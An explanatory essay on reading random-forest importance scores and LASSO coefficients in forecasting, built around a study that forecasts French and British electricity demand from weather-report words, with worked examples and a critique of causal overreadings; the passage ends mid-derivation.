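# Reading random-forest importance and LASSO coefficients as explanations of a forecasting model

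## What do an importance ranking and a LASSO coefficient claim to tell us?

Analysts use random-forest importance scores and LASSO coefficients to describe how a fitted prediction model uses its inputs. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its importance scores rank the inputs. LASSO is a kind of linear regression, and its coefficients are the positive or negative weights it gives to the inputs. Forecasters often publish both beside their tables of errors because nobody can tell how a random forest works by inspecting several hundred trees.

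### Forecasting models and test periods

A forecasting model is a rule that turns what is known at one time into an estimate of some quantity at the same time or later. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, write it as

$$Y_{t+h} = f_h(X_t) + U_{t+h}$$

Here $Y_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ periods ahead, $X_t$ is the list of predictors, $f_h$ is the rule the analyst estimates from past data, and $U_{t+h}$ is the part of the outcome the rule does not predict. A predictor, often called a "feature", can be an outside measurement such as temperature or a past value of the series itself.

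A model with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still forecast badly, as the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns. Forecasters therefore hold back some of the data, typically about a fifth, fit the model to the rest, and measure its errors on the part they held back. For a time series, this test period is usually the most recent data.

*Textual Data for Time Series Forecasting* (Obst, Ghattas and colleagues, 2019), the example used throughout, estimates daily national electricity demand in France and the United Kingdom using only the words of official weather reports. Each predictor is a score for one word, based on how often the word occurs in that day's report and marked down if many other reports use it too. The weather services write these reports after the event, so the model estimates a day's demand from the same day's text, and $h$ is zero. The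 team trained its models on data up to the end of 2013, used 2014 and 2015 to choose settings, refitted on all the data through 2015, and tested from 1 January 2016 onwards (974 days for France, 1,096 for the UK).

On the test period, the forest using the full vocabulary had an average error of 5.4% for French demand and 3.2% for British demand. The LASSO's average errors were 6.8% and 4.7%. A forest with four numerical predictors (time of year, day of the week, temperature and wind speed) had average errors of 2.7% and 2.3%. The word models are less accurate than ordinary ones, but they do forecast demand, so it makes sense to ask how.

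### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors. Take eight invented days:

| Day | Temperature (°C) | Weekend? | Demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 70 |
| B | 4 | no | 68 |
| C | 3 | yes | 60 |
| D | 5 | yes | 56 |
| E | 20 | no | 48 |
| F | 22 | no | 46 |
| G | 21 | yes | 42 |
| H | 23 | yes | 40 |

With no questions, the best single guess is the mean, 53.75 GW, and the squared errors add up to about 932. The algorithm tries every possible question and keeps the one that lowers this total most. Splitting the days into weekdays and weekends lowers it to 787, and splitting them at 12 degrees lowers it to 171, so the algorithm splits on temperature first. It then searches again within each half, and the weekend question lowers the squared error most in both halves. The finished tree has four end groups, and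 its forecast for a new day is the mean of that day's group: 69 GW for a cold weekday, 58 GW for a cold weekend day, 47 GW for a warm weekday and 41 GW for a warm weekend day.

These trees are unstable, meaning that changing a few observations can produce quite different questions. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, made use of this instability by growing many trees on slightly different versions of the data and averaging their predictions. Each version is a bootstrap resample, made by drawing $N$ times at random from the $N$ observations and putting each one back before the next draw, so some observations appear several times and others never. On five regression data sets, averaging cut the squared error on test data by 21% to 46%.

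The random forest adds a second source of variety. At each split the algorithm may choose only among a small random subset of the predictors. If the draw at the first split happened to offer the weekend question alone, the tree would have to start there, although temperature would do better. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, gives the reason for this apparent handicap in a bound on the forest's expected squared error:

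$$\text{error of the forest} \le \bar\rho \times \text{average error of a tree}$$

The factor $\bar\rho$ is a weighted correlation between the errors of two trees grown independently. When trees make different mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel out in the average. Restricting each split to a random subset of predictors keeps the trees different but makes each tree worse. For regression, Breiman found that a fairly large number of predictors per split worked best.

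The resampling also leaves something useful behind. Suppose the eight draws for one tree give A, C, C, D, F, G, G, G. Days B, E and H never came up, and they are that tree's out-of-bag observations. The tree has not seen them, so they can act as a small test set for it. The chance that a given observation escapes all $N$ draws is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

for any sizeable $N$, which is the "about one-third" of Breiman's article. Obst and colleagues had 3,287 French days in their combined training and validation data, so a standard resample would leave out roughly 1,200 of them for each tree. To get an out-of-bag forecast for a particular day, the computer averages only the trees whose resamples missed that day.

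In outline, Breiman's importance score measures how much the prediction error rises when the computer shuffles one predictor's values among these left-out observations.

### The LASSO

Linear regression makes a forecast by multiplying each predictor by a coefficient and adding up the results. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared errors on the training data. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, had two complaints about it. Its estimates often vary a great deal from sample to sample, which hurts prediction, and with many predictors it gives the analyst a long list of coefficients when a short list of the strongest would be more use. The LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") minimises this instead:

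$$\sum_{t}\Big(y_t - \beta_0 - \sum_{j}\beta_j x_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j}|\beta_j|$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors, where $x_{tj}$ is the value of predictor $j$ at time $t$. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, excluding the constant $\beta_0$. Tibshirani's original version caps $\sum_j|\beta_j|$ instead of penalizing it. This is equivalent, with a tighter cap corresponding to a larger $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the method is least squares. As $\lambda$ grows, a predictor keeps a non-zero coefficient only if it reduces the squared error enough to offset the penalty.

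When the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the LASSO moves every least-squares coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 2, coefficients of 5, −3 and 1 become 3, −1 and 0. Ridge regression, an older method that penalises squared coefficients, would multiply all three by the same fraction and set none of them to zero.

Tibshirani tried the LASSO on data from men with prostate cancer, using eight clinical measures to predict the level of a blood marker. It kept three: tumour volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had reached the seminal vesicles. He had first standardised the predictors to have a mean of zero and the same spread, since otherwise the penalty would depend on their units. The analyst must also choose $\lambda$. Obst and colleagues chose their models' settings by trying a range of values and taking the one with the lowest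 error on data from 2014 and 2015.

### Why people want to read a model

Breiman called a forest of trees "impenetrable" and introduced importance scores as a first step toward interpreting one. He had medical experiments in mind, where a doctor needs to know both how accurate the model is and which variables make it accurate.

In forecasting, explanations matter largely because they help people trust a model. Obst and colleagues call interpretability "of paramount importance" in professional load forecasting, where experts already know a good deal about what moves demand and can check a model against that knowledge. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* says that when people understand why a predictor works in a business forecast, they are more confident that the relationship will last and more likely to use the forecast.

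Readings also help people find errors. The forecasts of Obst and colleagues contain spikes in summer, which the team traced to winter words in summer reports. A June report might compare a flood to one in January, and the model treats the word "January" as it would on any other day. Someone who knows that the model relies on the names of months can check the summer reports for them.

The most ambitious use is to learn about the world. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) cites several articles in high-impact journals that used importance measures to explain the mechanisms behind observational data, although most of the measures were built to explain models or select predictors. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) calls this the "scientific" use and contrasts it with the "practical" one, in which an analyst only wants to know which variables an algorithm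 uses to make decisions. Vowels would limit explanations to the practical use.

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, provided the analyst first establishes which property of the world a given score measures. In their opening example, a data scientist fits a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals, gets a good fit on test data ($R^2$ of 0.90), and applies two well-regarded importance methods. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six predictors, but in different orders, so she cannot tell which predictor matters most until she has defined importance.

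### Three questions behind one chart

Importance can mean at least three things. One is how much a fitted model's forecasts depend on a predictor. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls this "model reliance" and ties it to a single model. In a simulated problem with two predictors and 300 data points, it shows several models that all fit well but differ in how much they rely on the first predictor. These results don't contradict each other, because each describes a different model. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance scores, similarly explains that scores based on prediction error measure reliance under a particular way of disturbing or removing a predictor, not statistical dependence in general.

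In a second sense, importance is how much information a predictor carries about the outcome, regardless of which model is fitted to the data. We must also choose whether to measure this for the predictor alone or given the other predictors, because a predictor can be informative by itself but redundant once the others are known. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome $Y$ equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$. $X_2$ alone predicts $Y$ well, so the two have a strong marginal association. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds nothing, so its conditional importance is zero.

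A feature can also be useless alone but informative when combined with another. If two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ is 1 only when exactly one lands heads, neither coin alone helps predict $Y$, but the two together determine it. A doctor may want to know both which biomarkers are associated with a disease and which tests the clinic could drop without losing accuracy. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can answer both questions.

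The third meaning is causal: how the outcome would change if somebody changed the predictor. *Causal models and predictors* fits a regression of monthly sales on advertising and gets a coefficient of 48.77, meaning each extra dollar of advertising goes with about 49 dollars of extra sales. That coefficient is good for forecasting sales from a known advertising budget, but the chapter warns against planning the budget with it, because high sales may be paying for the advertising. The surest way to find a causal effect is an experiment that assigns the change at random, but most forecasters have only records of what happened.

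Ice cream can separate all three. Textbooks like to use it to predict drownings: sales and drownings rise together in hot weather, so the regression describes the data correctly, yet as the lecture *Causal Inference I* points out, a ban on ice cream would save nobody. Electricity demand in a country that heats its homes with electricity works the same way with the sign reversed. Suppose that daily temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees, and that two invented rules hold:

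- demand in gigawatts is 70 minus the temperature, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 2;
- ice-cream sales in tonnes are 10 plus twice the temperature, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 3.

An analyst who has only the ice cream sales figures can build a good model from them. The model lowers its forecast by about 0.47 GW for every extra tonne sold, accounts for 85% of the variance in demand, and has a typical error of about 2.5 GW. Shuffling the sales figures raises that error to 8.6 GW. The model relies entirely on ice cream sales, although temperature drives demand.

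If the analyst also has the temperature, least squares with plenty of data gives a coefficient of −1 for temperature and 0 for ice cream, and shuffling the sales figures does not change the forecasts. The model has gone from relying entirely on ice cream sales to not using them at all, although the world has not changed. The information in the sales figures has not changed either. They still account for 85% of the variance on their own, and they add nothing once the temperature is known, which was also true before the analyst had the temperature.

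The causal effect of sales on demand is zero throughout. On a 12-degree day, expected sales are 34 tonnes. If a half-price offer doubled them, the first model would forecast a 16 GW fall in demand, but actual demand would not change, ignoring any change in the electricity used by freezers.

The right answer depends on who is asking. An engineer investigating a strange forecast needs to know what the model in use relies on, even if another model would not need it. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for the sales data needs to know what they add to a forecast that already uses temperature. Only someone who hopes to change the demand for electricity needs the causal effect, and the first model's excellent record on past data does not help with that.

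## How have forecasters used these numbers to say what a model has learned?

Obst and colleagues wanted to explain their forecasts as well as make them. They thought other researchers, who had used text to predict share prices, oil prices and taxi demand, had never looked closely at which parts of the text mattered. Three of the six authors worked for EDF, the French electricity company, and the team checked its findings against what forecasters already knew about electricity demand.

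### From a weather report to a row of numbers

The team took demand figures from the two national grid operators and averaged the half-hourly readings into daily ones. British demand fell steadily over the period, so they fitted a straight line to the decline, subtracted it before training and added it back to the forecasts. The British models therefore predict only departures from that trend.

The researchers collected 4,261 daily reports from Météo-France, covering January 2007 to August 2018, and 4,748 from the Met Office, covering 2006 to 2018. Each report is a short summary of the day's weather with the date at the top, such as "Monday 01 February 2016". The researchers deleted digits, punctuation, very common words such as "the", and any word that occurred fewer than seven times or in more than 40% of the reports. This removes "01" and "2016" from the example date but keeps "monday"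 and "february", so the model receives the day of the week and the month along with the words about the weather. The cleaned reports contain 3,312 different words in French and 1,202 in English. French reports average 103 words and British ones 50.

Each word then gets a score in each report, known as its TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

$$x_{d,w} = f_{d,w} \times \ln\left(\frac{N}{n_w + 1}\right)$$

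Here $f_{d,w}$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in report $d$, adjusted for the report's length; $N$ is the number of reports; and $n_w$ is the number of reports that contain $w$.

If the British report above has 50 words after cleaning and uses "february" once, and adjusting for length means dividing by the number of words, then $f$ is 1/50, or 0.02. The British training years, 2006 to 2013, have 2,922 reports, 226 of them from February. If "february" appears in all of those reports and no others, the logarithm is $\ln(2922/227) \approx 2.56$ and the score is about 0.051. On the same assumptions, "monday" would appear in 418 reports and score 0.039. Every word missing from the report scores zero, so the report becomes a row of 1,202 numbers, nearly all of them zeros.

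### Choosing 52 words

The team had 2,557 French reports and 2,922 British ones from the training years, plus 730 for each country from the two validation years. That is not many for a vocabulary of thousands of words, so they used random-forest importance to reduce the vocabulary. They grew a forest on the training and validation years together and ranked the words by out-of-bag importance. They then grew further forests, adding words in order from the top of the ranking, and recorded how well each forest predicted its out-of-bag observations. After ten repetitions, they kept the number of words with the best median result.

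For France that number was 52, although the curve had nearly flattened by 36. The British results looked similar, so the team used 52 there too. The shorter list slightly lowered the forest's error for France and left it about the same for Britain, and the team did not know why the countries differed. The shorter list made more difference to the neural networks, which the team could not train successfully on the full vocabulary.

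This study therefore used importance scores twice, first to select the words and later to explain the model. Explanation is the more demanding use because it depends on the order of the words and the reason each one helps. Neither matters for selection, where a list of 52 words is good if a model forecasts well with it.

The table gives each model's errors on the test period. The percentage is the average size of the error relative to actual demand. $R^2$ compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant forecast at the test period's average. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the constant scores 0 or less.

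| Model | France: error | France: $R^2$ | UK: error | UK: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest on four numerical predictors | 2.74% | 0.96 | 2.28% | 0.94 |
| Forest, full vocabulary | 5.40% | 0.85 | 3.19% | 0.85 |
| Forest, 52 words | 5.28% | 0.86 | 3.22% | 0.85 |
| LASSO | 6.81% | 0.82 | 4.70% | 0.69 |
| Simple neural network | 5.09% | 0.89 | 3.68% | 0.83 |
| Convolutional neural network | 6.18% | 0.84 | 4.23% | 0.78 |
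| Recurrent neural network | 4.83% | 0.90 | 3.55% | 0.82 |

The LASSO has the largest error in both countries. The team largely expected this from a linear method and say they included it mainly for interpretation. But the only chart of demand coefficients they print is for the British LASSO, which has the lowest $R^2$ of their demand models. It leaves 31% of the variation in British demand unexplained, about twice as much as the forest does. The chart shows how the LASSO makes its forecasts. It would take further argument to draw conclusions from it about how the better models work, and still more to draw conclusions about how people use electricity.

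### What the team concluded

The team's conclusions mix claims about what a model relies on, what information a word carries, and what causes demand to change.

Months and weekend days are among the random forest's twenty most important words, and from this the forecasters conclude that the forest "naturally extracts calendar information" from the reports. This is a claim about what the forest relies on, and the evidence fits it well, because the forest's out-of-bag errors grow when those words are scrambled. However, the date is printed at the top of the reports, so little extraction was needed.

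The team then explain why these words matter. Demand is higher in winter than in summer, and it drops at weekends because most businesses close and people stay at home. These causal claims about electricity use are surely right, but they come from what the experts already knew. An importance score has no sign, so the ranking could look the same in a country where demand rose every weekend.

The scores show directly that the forest relies much more on the word "august" than on "july". The team say that this agrees with expert knowledge, especially in France, where most people take their holidays in August and demand falls furthest. The holiday explanation is plausible, and the ranking is what we would expect if it were true. But the scores cannot show that holidays are the reason, because "august" stands for everything that happens in that month, and the study does not test the holiday explanation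 against any other.

"Snow", "freezing" and "thunderstorms" also rank high. The team attribute this to the words being typical of winter or summer, which means they help by indicating the time of year. This also explains the false spikes in the summer forecasts. The team do not say how much "snow" adds to a model that already has "january". It may add something, since a snowy January day is probably colder than a dry one and people heat their homes more.

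The team describe the LASSO results in openly causal terms. TF-IDF scores are never negative, so they take the sign of a coefficient as the direction of the word's impact. They write that the presence of a word with a positive coefficient "causes a rise" in the series, and that a word with a negative coefficient brings a decline. They say that winter words, which have positive coefficients, "increase the load demand as expected", while summer words reduce it.

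This cannot be literally true of reports written after the event, as the team's model of British wind speed shows. Its largest positive coefficients belong to words such as "gales", "windy" and "strong", and "fog" and "mist" have strongly negative ones. This LASSO was the team's best single model for British wind, but a meteorologist's use of the word "gales" could not have made the previous day windier.

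The sentence has two more sensible readings. It could mean that a higher score for the word raises the LASSO's forecast when the other scores stay the same. That is a claim about what the model relies on, and it is true of any positive coefficient in a linear model. Or it could mean that the thing the word describes, such as freezing weather, raises demand. This is probably closer to what the team meant, but it is a causal claim, and the coefficient alone can't support it.

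The team also treats the size of each coefficient as a measure of how far a month or a day moves demand. The coefficients for January and February are the highest and nearly equal, which they attribute to the similarity of the two months. Sunday's coefficient is much more negative than Saturday's, which they explain by a significant fall in demand on Sundays. They add that the forest and the LASSO largely pick out the same words, and they call this proof that the results are consistent.

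Based on these findings, these forecasters hope that a text-based method might eventually help people understand which phenomena explain a time series and how much each contributes. They have moved from describing the model to describing the world. The change is easy to miss because most of the individual statements about demand are true and any forecaster would agree with them.

### "Drivers" of electricity demand

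Forecasters still publish explanations based on these numbers, and there is still demand for such explanations. *News and Load* (2023), which uses news articles to forecast electricity demand, criticizes earlier text-based studies for giving little insight into how the text improves forecasts.

Forecasters often describe a model's most important predictors as "drivers" of demand. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) ranks its predictors by SHAP values, which measure how far each predictor moves individual forecasts up or down. The previous day's demand comes first, and the day of the week, the month and the day of the year come second, sixth and ninth. The paper says this confirms that weekly and seasonal patterns are the second most important "structural driver" of demand in the region. But the scores only show what moves the model's forecasts. The previous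 day's demand moves them most, mainly because the weather, the working week and people's habits carry over from one day to the next. If a factory shut down for one day, a model of this kind would lower its forecast for the following day, even if the factory had reopened.

*Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks* (2025) forecasts demand with an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, but uses a different model to find out which predictors drive demand. It fits a random forest to the data and reports that forest's importance scores. Previous demand gets 64.3% of the total, and the study describes the weather variables as "relevant but not dominant drivers". The forest is less accurate than the LSTM and misses sudden peaks in demand. Its scores measure how much the forest relies on each predictor, and the LSTM may use the same predictors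 quite differently.

### Singapore's economic growth

A "nowcast" is an estimate of the current quarter's growth made before the official figure comes out. In the doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) nowcasts Singapore's GDP growth from about seventy economic and social variables, with data from 1990 to mid-2023. The thesis compares nine models, refitting each one every quarter as new data arrive, and tests them on the 26 quarters from the start of 2017.

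The thesis explains how it interprets its models more fully than most forecasting studies do. For the LASSO and similar linear models, the sign of a coefficient gives "the direction of the effect" and its size gives the strength. For the forest, Attolico uses impurity importance, which scores a predictor by the fall in training error at every split that uses it. (In the eight-day example of electricity demand, temperature's score would include the fall from 932 to 171 at the first split.) The thesis defends this choice by arguing that the score is a by-product of growing the trees, so it needs no separate method of explanation, and that it gives a single number for each predictor and can reflect curved relationships and interactions. The thesis also argues that the scores provide an overview of the "primary economic determinants" and of how they change from one period to another.

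Attolico concedes that correlated predictors can inflate the score and that permutation importance might reduce the problem, though it takes more computation. The extra computation is small for 134 quarters of data, even with many repetitions. Attolico also warns that the scores do not show direct cause and effect. Attolico defends the score mostly as convenient, and only the phrase about determinants explains what it is supposed to show about the economy.

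Industrial production has the highest average importance in the forest, at 0.224, followed by the amount of air cargo loaded, at 0.217. The 95% intervals around these figures are 0.355 and 0.431 wide, so the order of the two means very little. The order also changes over time. Industrial production led by 0.262 to 0.093 before the pandemic, and air cargo led by 0.405 to 0.208 afterwards. Attolico says that the forest was capturing structural shifts in the economy. The forest did come to rely more on air cargo, but it is weak evidence of what happened in the economy, because its typical error over the whole test was the second largest of the nine models, about twice that of the elastic net, a relative of the LASSO. A statistical procedure for choosing the best models left the forest out of the combined nowcasts.

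The LASSO's two largest average coefficients are 1.684 for growth in employee compensation and −1.657 for growth in unit labour cost. By the thesis's rule, this means that higher pay strongly raises GDP and higher labour costs reduce it by almost the same amount. But unit labour cost is usually defined as compensation divided by real output, so growth in compensation minus growth in unit labour cost is roughly growth in output, which is what the model is trying to estimate. The LASSO may simply have recovered GDP growth from this accounting relationship. That would make for an excellent nowcast, and the LASSO was the most accurate of the nine models in the years before the pandemic, when the two coefficients were 3.10 and −3.08. However, the coefficients would not show what happens to GDP if wages rise.

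The thesis describes the labour market as a channel for economic shocks and reports that the penalised linear models gave labour variables more weight during the pandemic. Its tables mostly show the opposite. The LASSO's average coefficient for employee compensation fell from 3.10 to 1.56, and the ridge regression's coefficient for unit labour cost shrank from −2.57 to −0.19. A labour variable moved up into the top ten only in the elastic net.

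Attolico infers that the predictors shared by several models have "structural significance" and advises policymakers to monitor industrial production, labour costs and air cargo closely. This advice doesn't depend on whether these variables cause growth, because a variable is worth watching if it helps to estimate GDP before the official figure appears. But Attolico also hopes the thesis will show policymakers how shocks travel through the economy, and for that they would need to know which variables affect others.

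Economists also draw conclusions from how few predictors a model needs. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) nowcast Australian wage growth using notes from about 22,000 interviews with firms and other organisations. Indicators drawn from the text, together with methods that can handle many predictors, improved accuracy by around 20%. A small number of variables seemed to account for the gain, and the team conclude that the signal is "sparse", meaning that few of the available variables carry useful information about wages. A short list of predictors from a LASSO would not be enough to establish this claim about the data, because the LASSO penalty is designed to produce short lists.

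### Deaths and cases of dengue

Health forecasters make similar claims. In *Dengue dynamics, predictions, and future increase under changing monsoon climate in India*, Sophia, Roxy and colleagues (2025) fitted a random forest to weekly dengue deaths in the Indian district of Pune. The predictors were temperature 20 weeks earlier, rainfall 11 weeks earlier, humidity six weeks earlier, and counts of unusually wet and dry days in the monsoon. The predictions for two test years had a correlation of 0.77 with actual deaths.

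Temperature received 41% of the importance and rainfall 29%, and the team conclude that temperature drives 41% of the model's predictive skill. But the software scales the five scores to add up to 100%, and would do so even for a model with no skill. The scores also don't show that the model would lose 41% of its skill without temperature, since humidity and rainfall might make up for some of the loss.

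Sophia and colleagues then fed climate projections into the forest, which predicted that dengue deaths would rise by up to 112% by 2100 under the highest emissions. To find out why, they removed the trend from one predictor at a time and reran the projections. The warming trend added 12–22% to projected deaths, depending on the emissions scenario, and the rainfall trend reduced them by 2–4%. This method shows what the projections depend on better than dividing up importance scores does, but it still describes only the model. Whether actual deaths in Pune would respond to warming in the same way is a causal question, and the team acknowledge that their model leaves out social, economic and demographic influences.

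Some forecasters state the limits of importance scores and then draw conclusions that exceed them. Satoto, Pascawati and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors*, forecast monthly cases in five districts of Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Rainfall in the previous month, temperature and humidity together account for just over 60% of their forest's impurity importance. They warn that these figures are not causal effect sizes, but later say that the ranking reinforces the evidence that "weather-driven mosquito ecology strongly governs seasonal dengue dynamics". They may well be right, but the support comes from the biological and epidemiological studies they cite. The forest would have ranked rainfall just as high if rain had only fallen in the same months as some other cause.

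## How is random-forest importance computed, and what does it estimate?

Random-forest software computes two different scores called "importance". Permutation importance, Breiman's measure, comes from shuffling predictors in the out-of-bag data, and impurity importance comes from the splits made on the training data. The two scores often rank the same predictors highest but can rank the rest very differently, and chart captions do not always specify which score is shown.

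### Shuffling a predictor

Suppose a forest includes the eight-day tree from earlier, which splits the days at 12 degrees and then by weekend, and that the tree's resample left out the six days below. To score temperature, the computer first forecasts these days with their actual temperatures. It then shuffles the six temperatures among the days, leaves everything else unchanged, and forecasts again with the same tree.

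| Day | Temp. (°C) | Weekend? | Demand (GW) | Forecast | Squared error | Shuffled temp. | New forecast | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | no | 71 | 69 | 4 | 19 | 47 | 576 |
| Q | 6 | no | 66 | 69 | 9 | 4 | 69 | 9 |
| R | 4 | yes | 59 | 58 | 1 | 22 | 41 | 324 |
| S | 19 | no | 48 | 47 | 1 | 24 | 47 | 1 |
| T | 24 | no | 45 | 47 | 4 | 1 | 69 | 576 |
| U | 22 | yes | 42 | 41 | 1 | 6 | 58 | 256 |

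The mean squared error rises from 3.3 to 290.3, so temperature scores 287 for this tree. If the computer instead shuffles the weekend column, making P and T the weekend days, the error rises to 53.3 and that column scores 50.

The forest's score is the average over all its trees. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

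$$\hat I(X_j) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\text{MSE}_b^{(j)} - \text{MSE}_b\right]$$

Here $B$ is the number of trees, $\text{MSE}_b$ is the mean squared error of tree $b$ on its own out-of-bag observations, and $\text{MSE}_b^{(j)}$ is its error on the same observations after shuffling the values of predictor $j$. A useless predictor scores about zero. Its score is sometimes slightly negative because shuffling can improve the forecasts by chance.

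Luck affects the large scores too. Temperature's score averages 209.5 over all 720 possible orders of the six temperatures, well below 287, and the weekend's score averages 29.2. A forest with hundreds of trees and many more left-out days averages out most of this luck. Even so, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, advise repeating the analysis with several random seeds before interpreting the scores.

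Shuffling a predictor such as temperature also differs from growing a new forest without it, because the existing trees still use the temperature column, which now contains the wrong temperatures.

### Adding up the splits

Impurity importance needs no shuffling and no left-out data. "Impurity" is a measure of how much the outcomes in a group of observations differ, and in regression it is usually their variance. Each split divides a group into two less varied ones, and the predictor used for the split gets credit for the improvement. The documentation of scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*, part of a widely used Python library, gives the improvement from one split as

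$$\frac{N_t}{N}\left(v - \frac{N_L}{N_t}v_L - \frac{N_R}{N_t}v_R\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training observations, $N_t$ is the number in the group before the split, $N_L$ and $N_R$ are the numbers on each side after it, and $v$, $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the impurities of the three groups.

When variance is the impurity measure, this is the fall in the sum of squared errors, divided by $N$. In the eight-day tree, the temperature split lowers that sum by 760.5. The weekend splits lower it by another 121 among the cold days and 36 among the warm ones. Temperature's score is therefore 760.5/8, or about 95, and the weekend's is 157/8, or about 20. A feature's score for the whole forest is the average of its scores over the trees.

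The credit depends on the order of the splits. If only the weekend question had been available at the first split, the tree would have split on temperature second. It would have ended with the same four groups of days and forecasts, but the weekend's share of the fall would have been 144.5 instead of 157, and temperature's 773 instead of 760.5. Permutation importance would be the same for both trees, as long as they send each left-out day to the same group.

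People use impurity importance largely because it is fast. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, compared its running time with that of permutation importance on genetic data from 364 people, with about 380,000 predictors. Growing the forest and computing impurity importance took about seven minutes, while growing it and computing permutation importance took six hours.

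### Predictors with many possible split points

Impurity importance uses the same training data to choose the best split and to measure how good that split is. The best split therefore nearly always looks like an improvement, even if the predictor is pure noise.

The eight-day tree shows how random noise can receive credit for reducing error. After its three splits, 14 units of squared error remain, because the two days in each group still differ slightly. Suppose the analyst adds a column of random numbers and lets the tree keep splitting until every day has its own group. The random number is different every day, so it can separate A from B, or C from D, just as well as temperature can. The tree will use it for some of these splits and give it part of the credit for removing the remaining error, although it is useless for forecasting a new day. The tree cannot use the weekend column for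 these splits, since both days in each group have the same value.

A predictor with many different values also has more chances to look good earlier in the tree. A yes-or-no predictor allows one split, four unordered categories allow seven, ten allow 511, and a continuous measurement with 120 different values allows 119. If each split of a useless predictor had a 5% chance of looking good, and the chances were independent, at least one of seven splits would look good about 30% of the time. Splits of the same predictor overlap, so the true figure is lower than 30%, but it is still above the 5% for a single split.

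Strobl and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of 1,000 data sets, each with 120 observations, a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the predictors had anything to do with the outcome, impurity importance still strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. (For yes-or-no outcomes it usually goes by the name "Gini importance", after the measure of impurity.)

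They then made the outcome depend on the two-category predictor alone. Even in the strongest version, where the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, impurity importance did not identify that predictor as the relevant one.

Permutation importance did better, but it had a subtler problem. The useless predictors averaged about zero, as they should, but the score of the 20-category predictor varied most from one data set to the next. Trees choose such a predictor often and near the top, so shuffling it changes many forecasts, for better or worse. In a single data set it could easily come first. The table shows how often the informative predictor had the highest permutation importance:

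| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest, raw score | Standard forest, scaled score | Modified forest, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 23% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 50% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 77% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

Picking one of the five predictors at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the raw score was no better than guessing when the effect was weakest. The modified forest chooses its splits with statistical tests that account for the number of categories. It also draws its samples without replacement, because Strobl and colleagues found that drawing with replacement exaggerates chance associations, especially for predictors with many categories.

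This was a small data set with a yes-or-no outcome, but Nembrini and colleagues found the same bias in regression forests. They also found that impurity importance favours two-category predictors with evenly sized categories over those with one rare category. The bias grows with tree depth, as *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* proves for noise predictors. By default, scikit-learn grows its trees to full depth.

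In scikit-learn's documentation example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a random forest predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. It correctly classifies every passenger in the training data and 81% of those in the test data. Impurity importance ranks a column of random numbers, added as a check, among the most important predictors.

Words in weather reports, like the predictors in these simulations, differ in how many possible splits they offer. A word that appears in eight reports has at most nine different TF-IDF scores, counting zero, and so at most eight possible splits. A word that appears in a thousand reports can easily have a hundred possible splits, because its score also depends on the length of each report. Impurity importance would favour the common word even if neither word helped to forecast demand.

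Gilles Louppe, a scikit-learn developer, defended impurity importance on the project's mailing list, arguing that it is provably unbiased if the trees choose their splits completely at random and stop before they start splitting on noise. The proof does not cover ordinary forests, which search for the best split. In *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*, Louppe (2018) added that it is not always clear what permutation importance measures, because the answer depends on the model. He is right, but this is a drawback only for someone who wants to learn about the data. An engineer who wants to know what a particular forest relies on needs a score that depends on that forest.

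In one corrected version of the score, Nembrini and colleagues let the trees split on shuffled copies of the predictors as well as the originals, then subtract each copy's score from its original's. This removed the bias in their simulations, and the method took nine minutes on the large genetic data set.

### What permutation importance estimates

Gregorutti and colleagues worked out what permutation importance would be for an ideal model, one that always forecasts the true average outcome for the given predictors. They assumed that each predictor makes its own separate contribution to the outcome:

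$$Y = f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots + f_p(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

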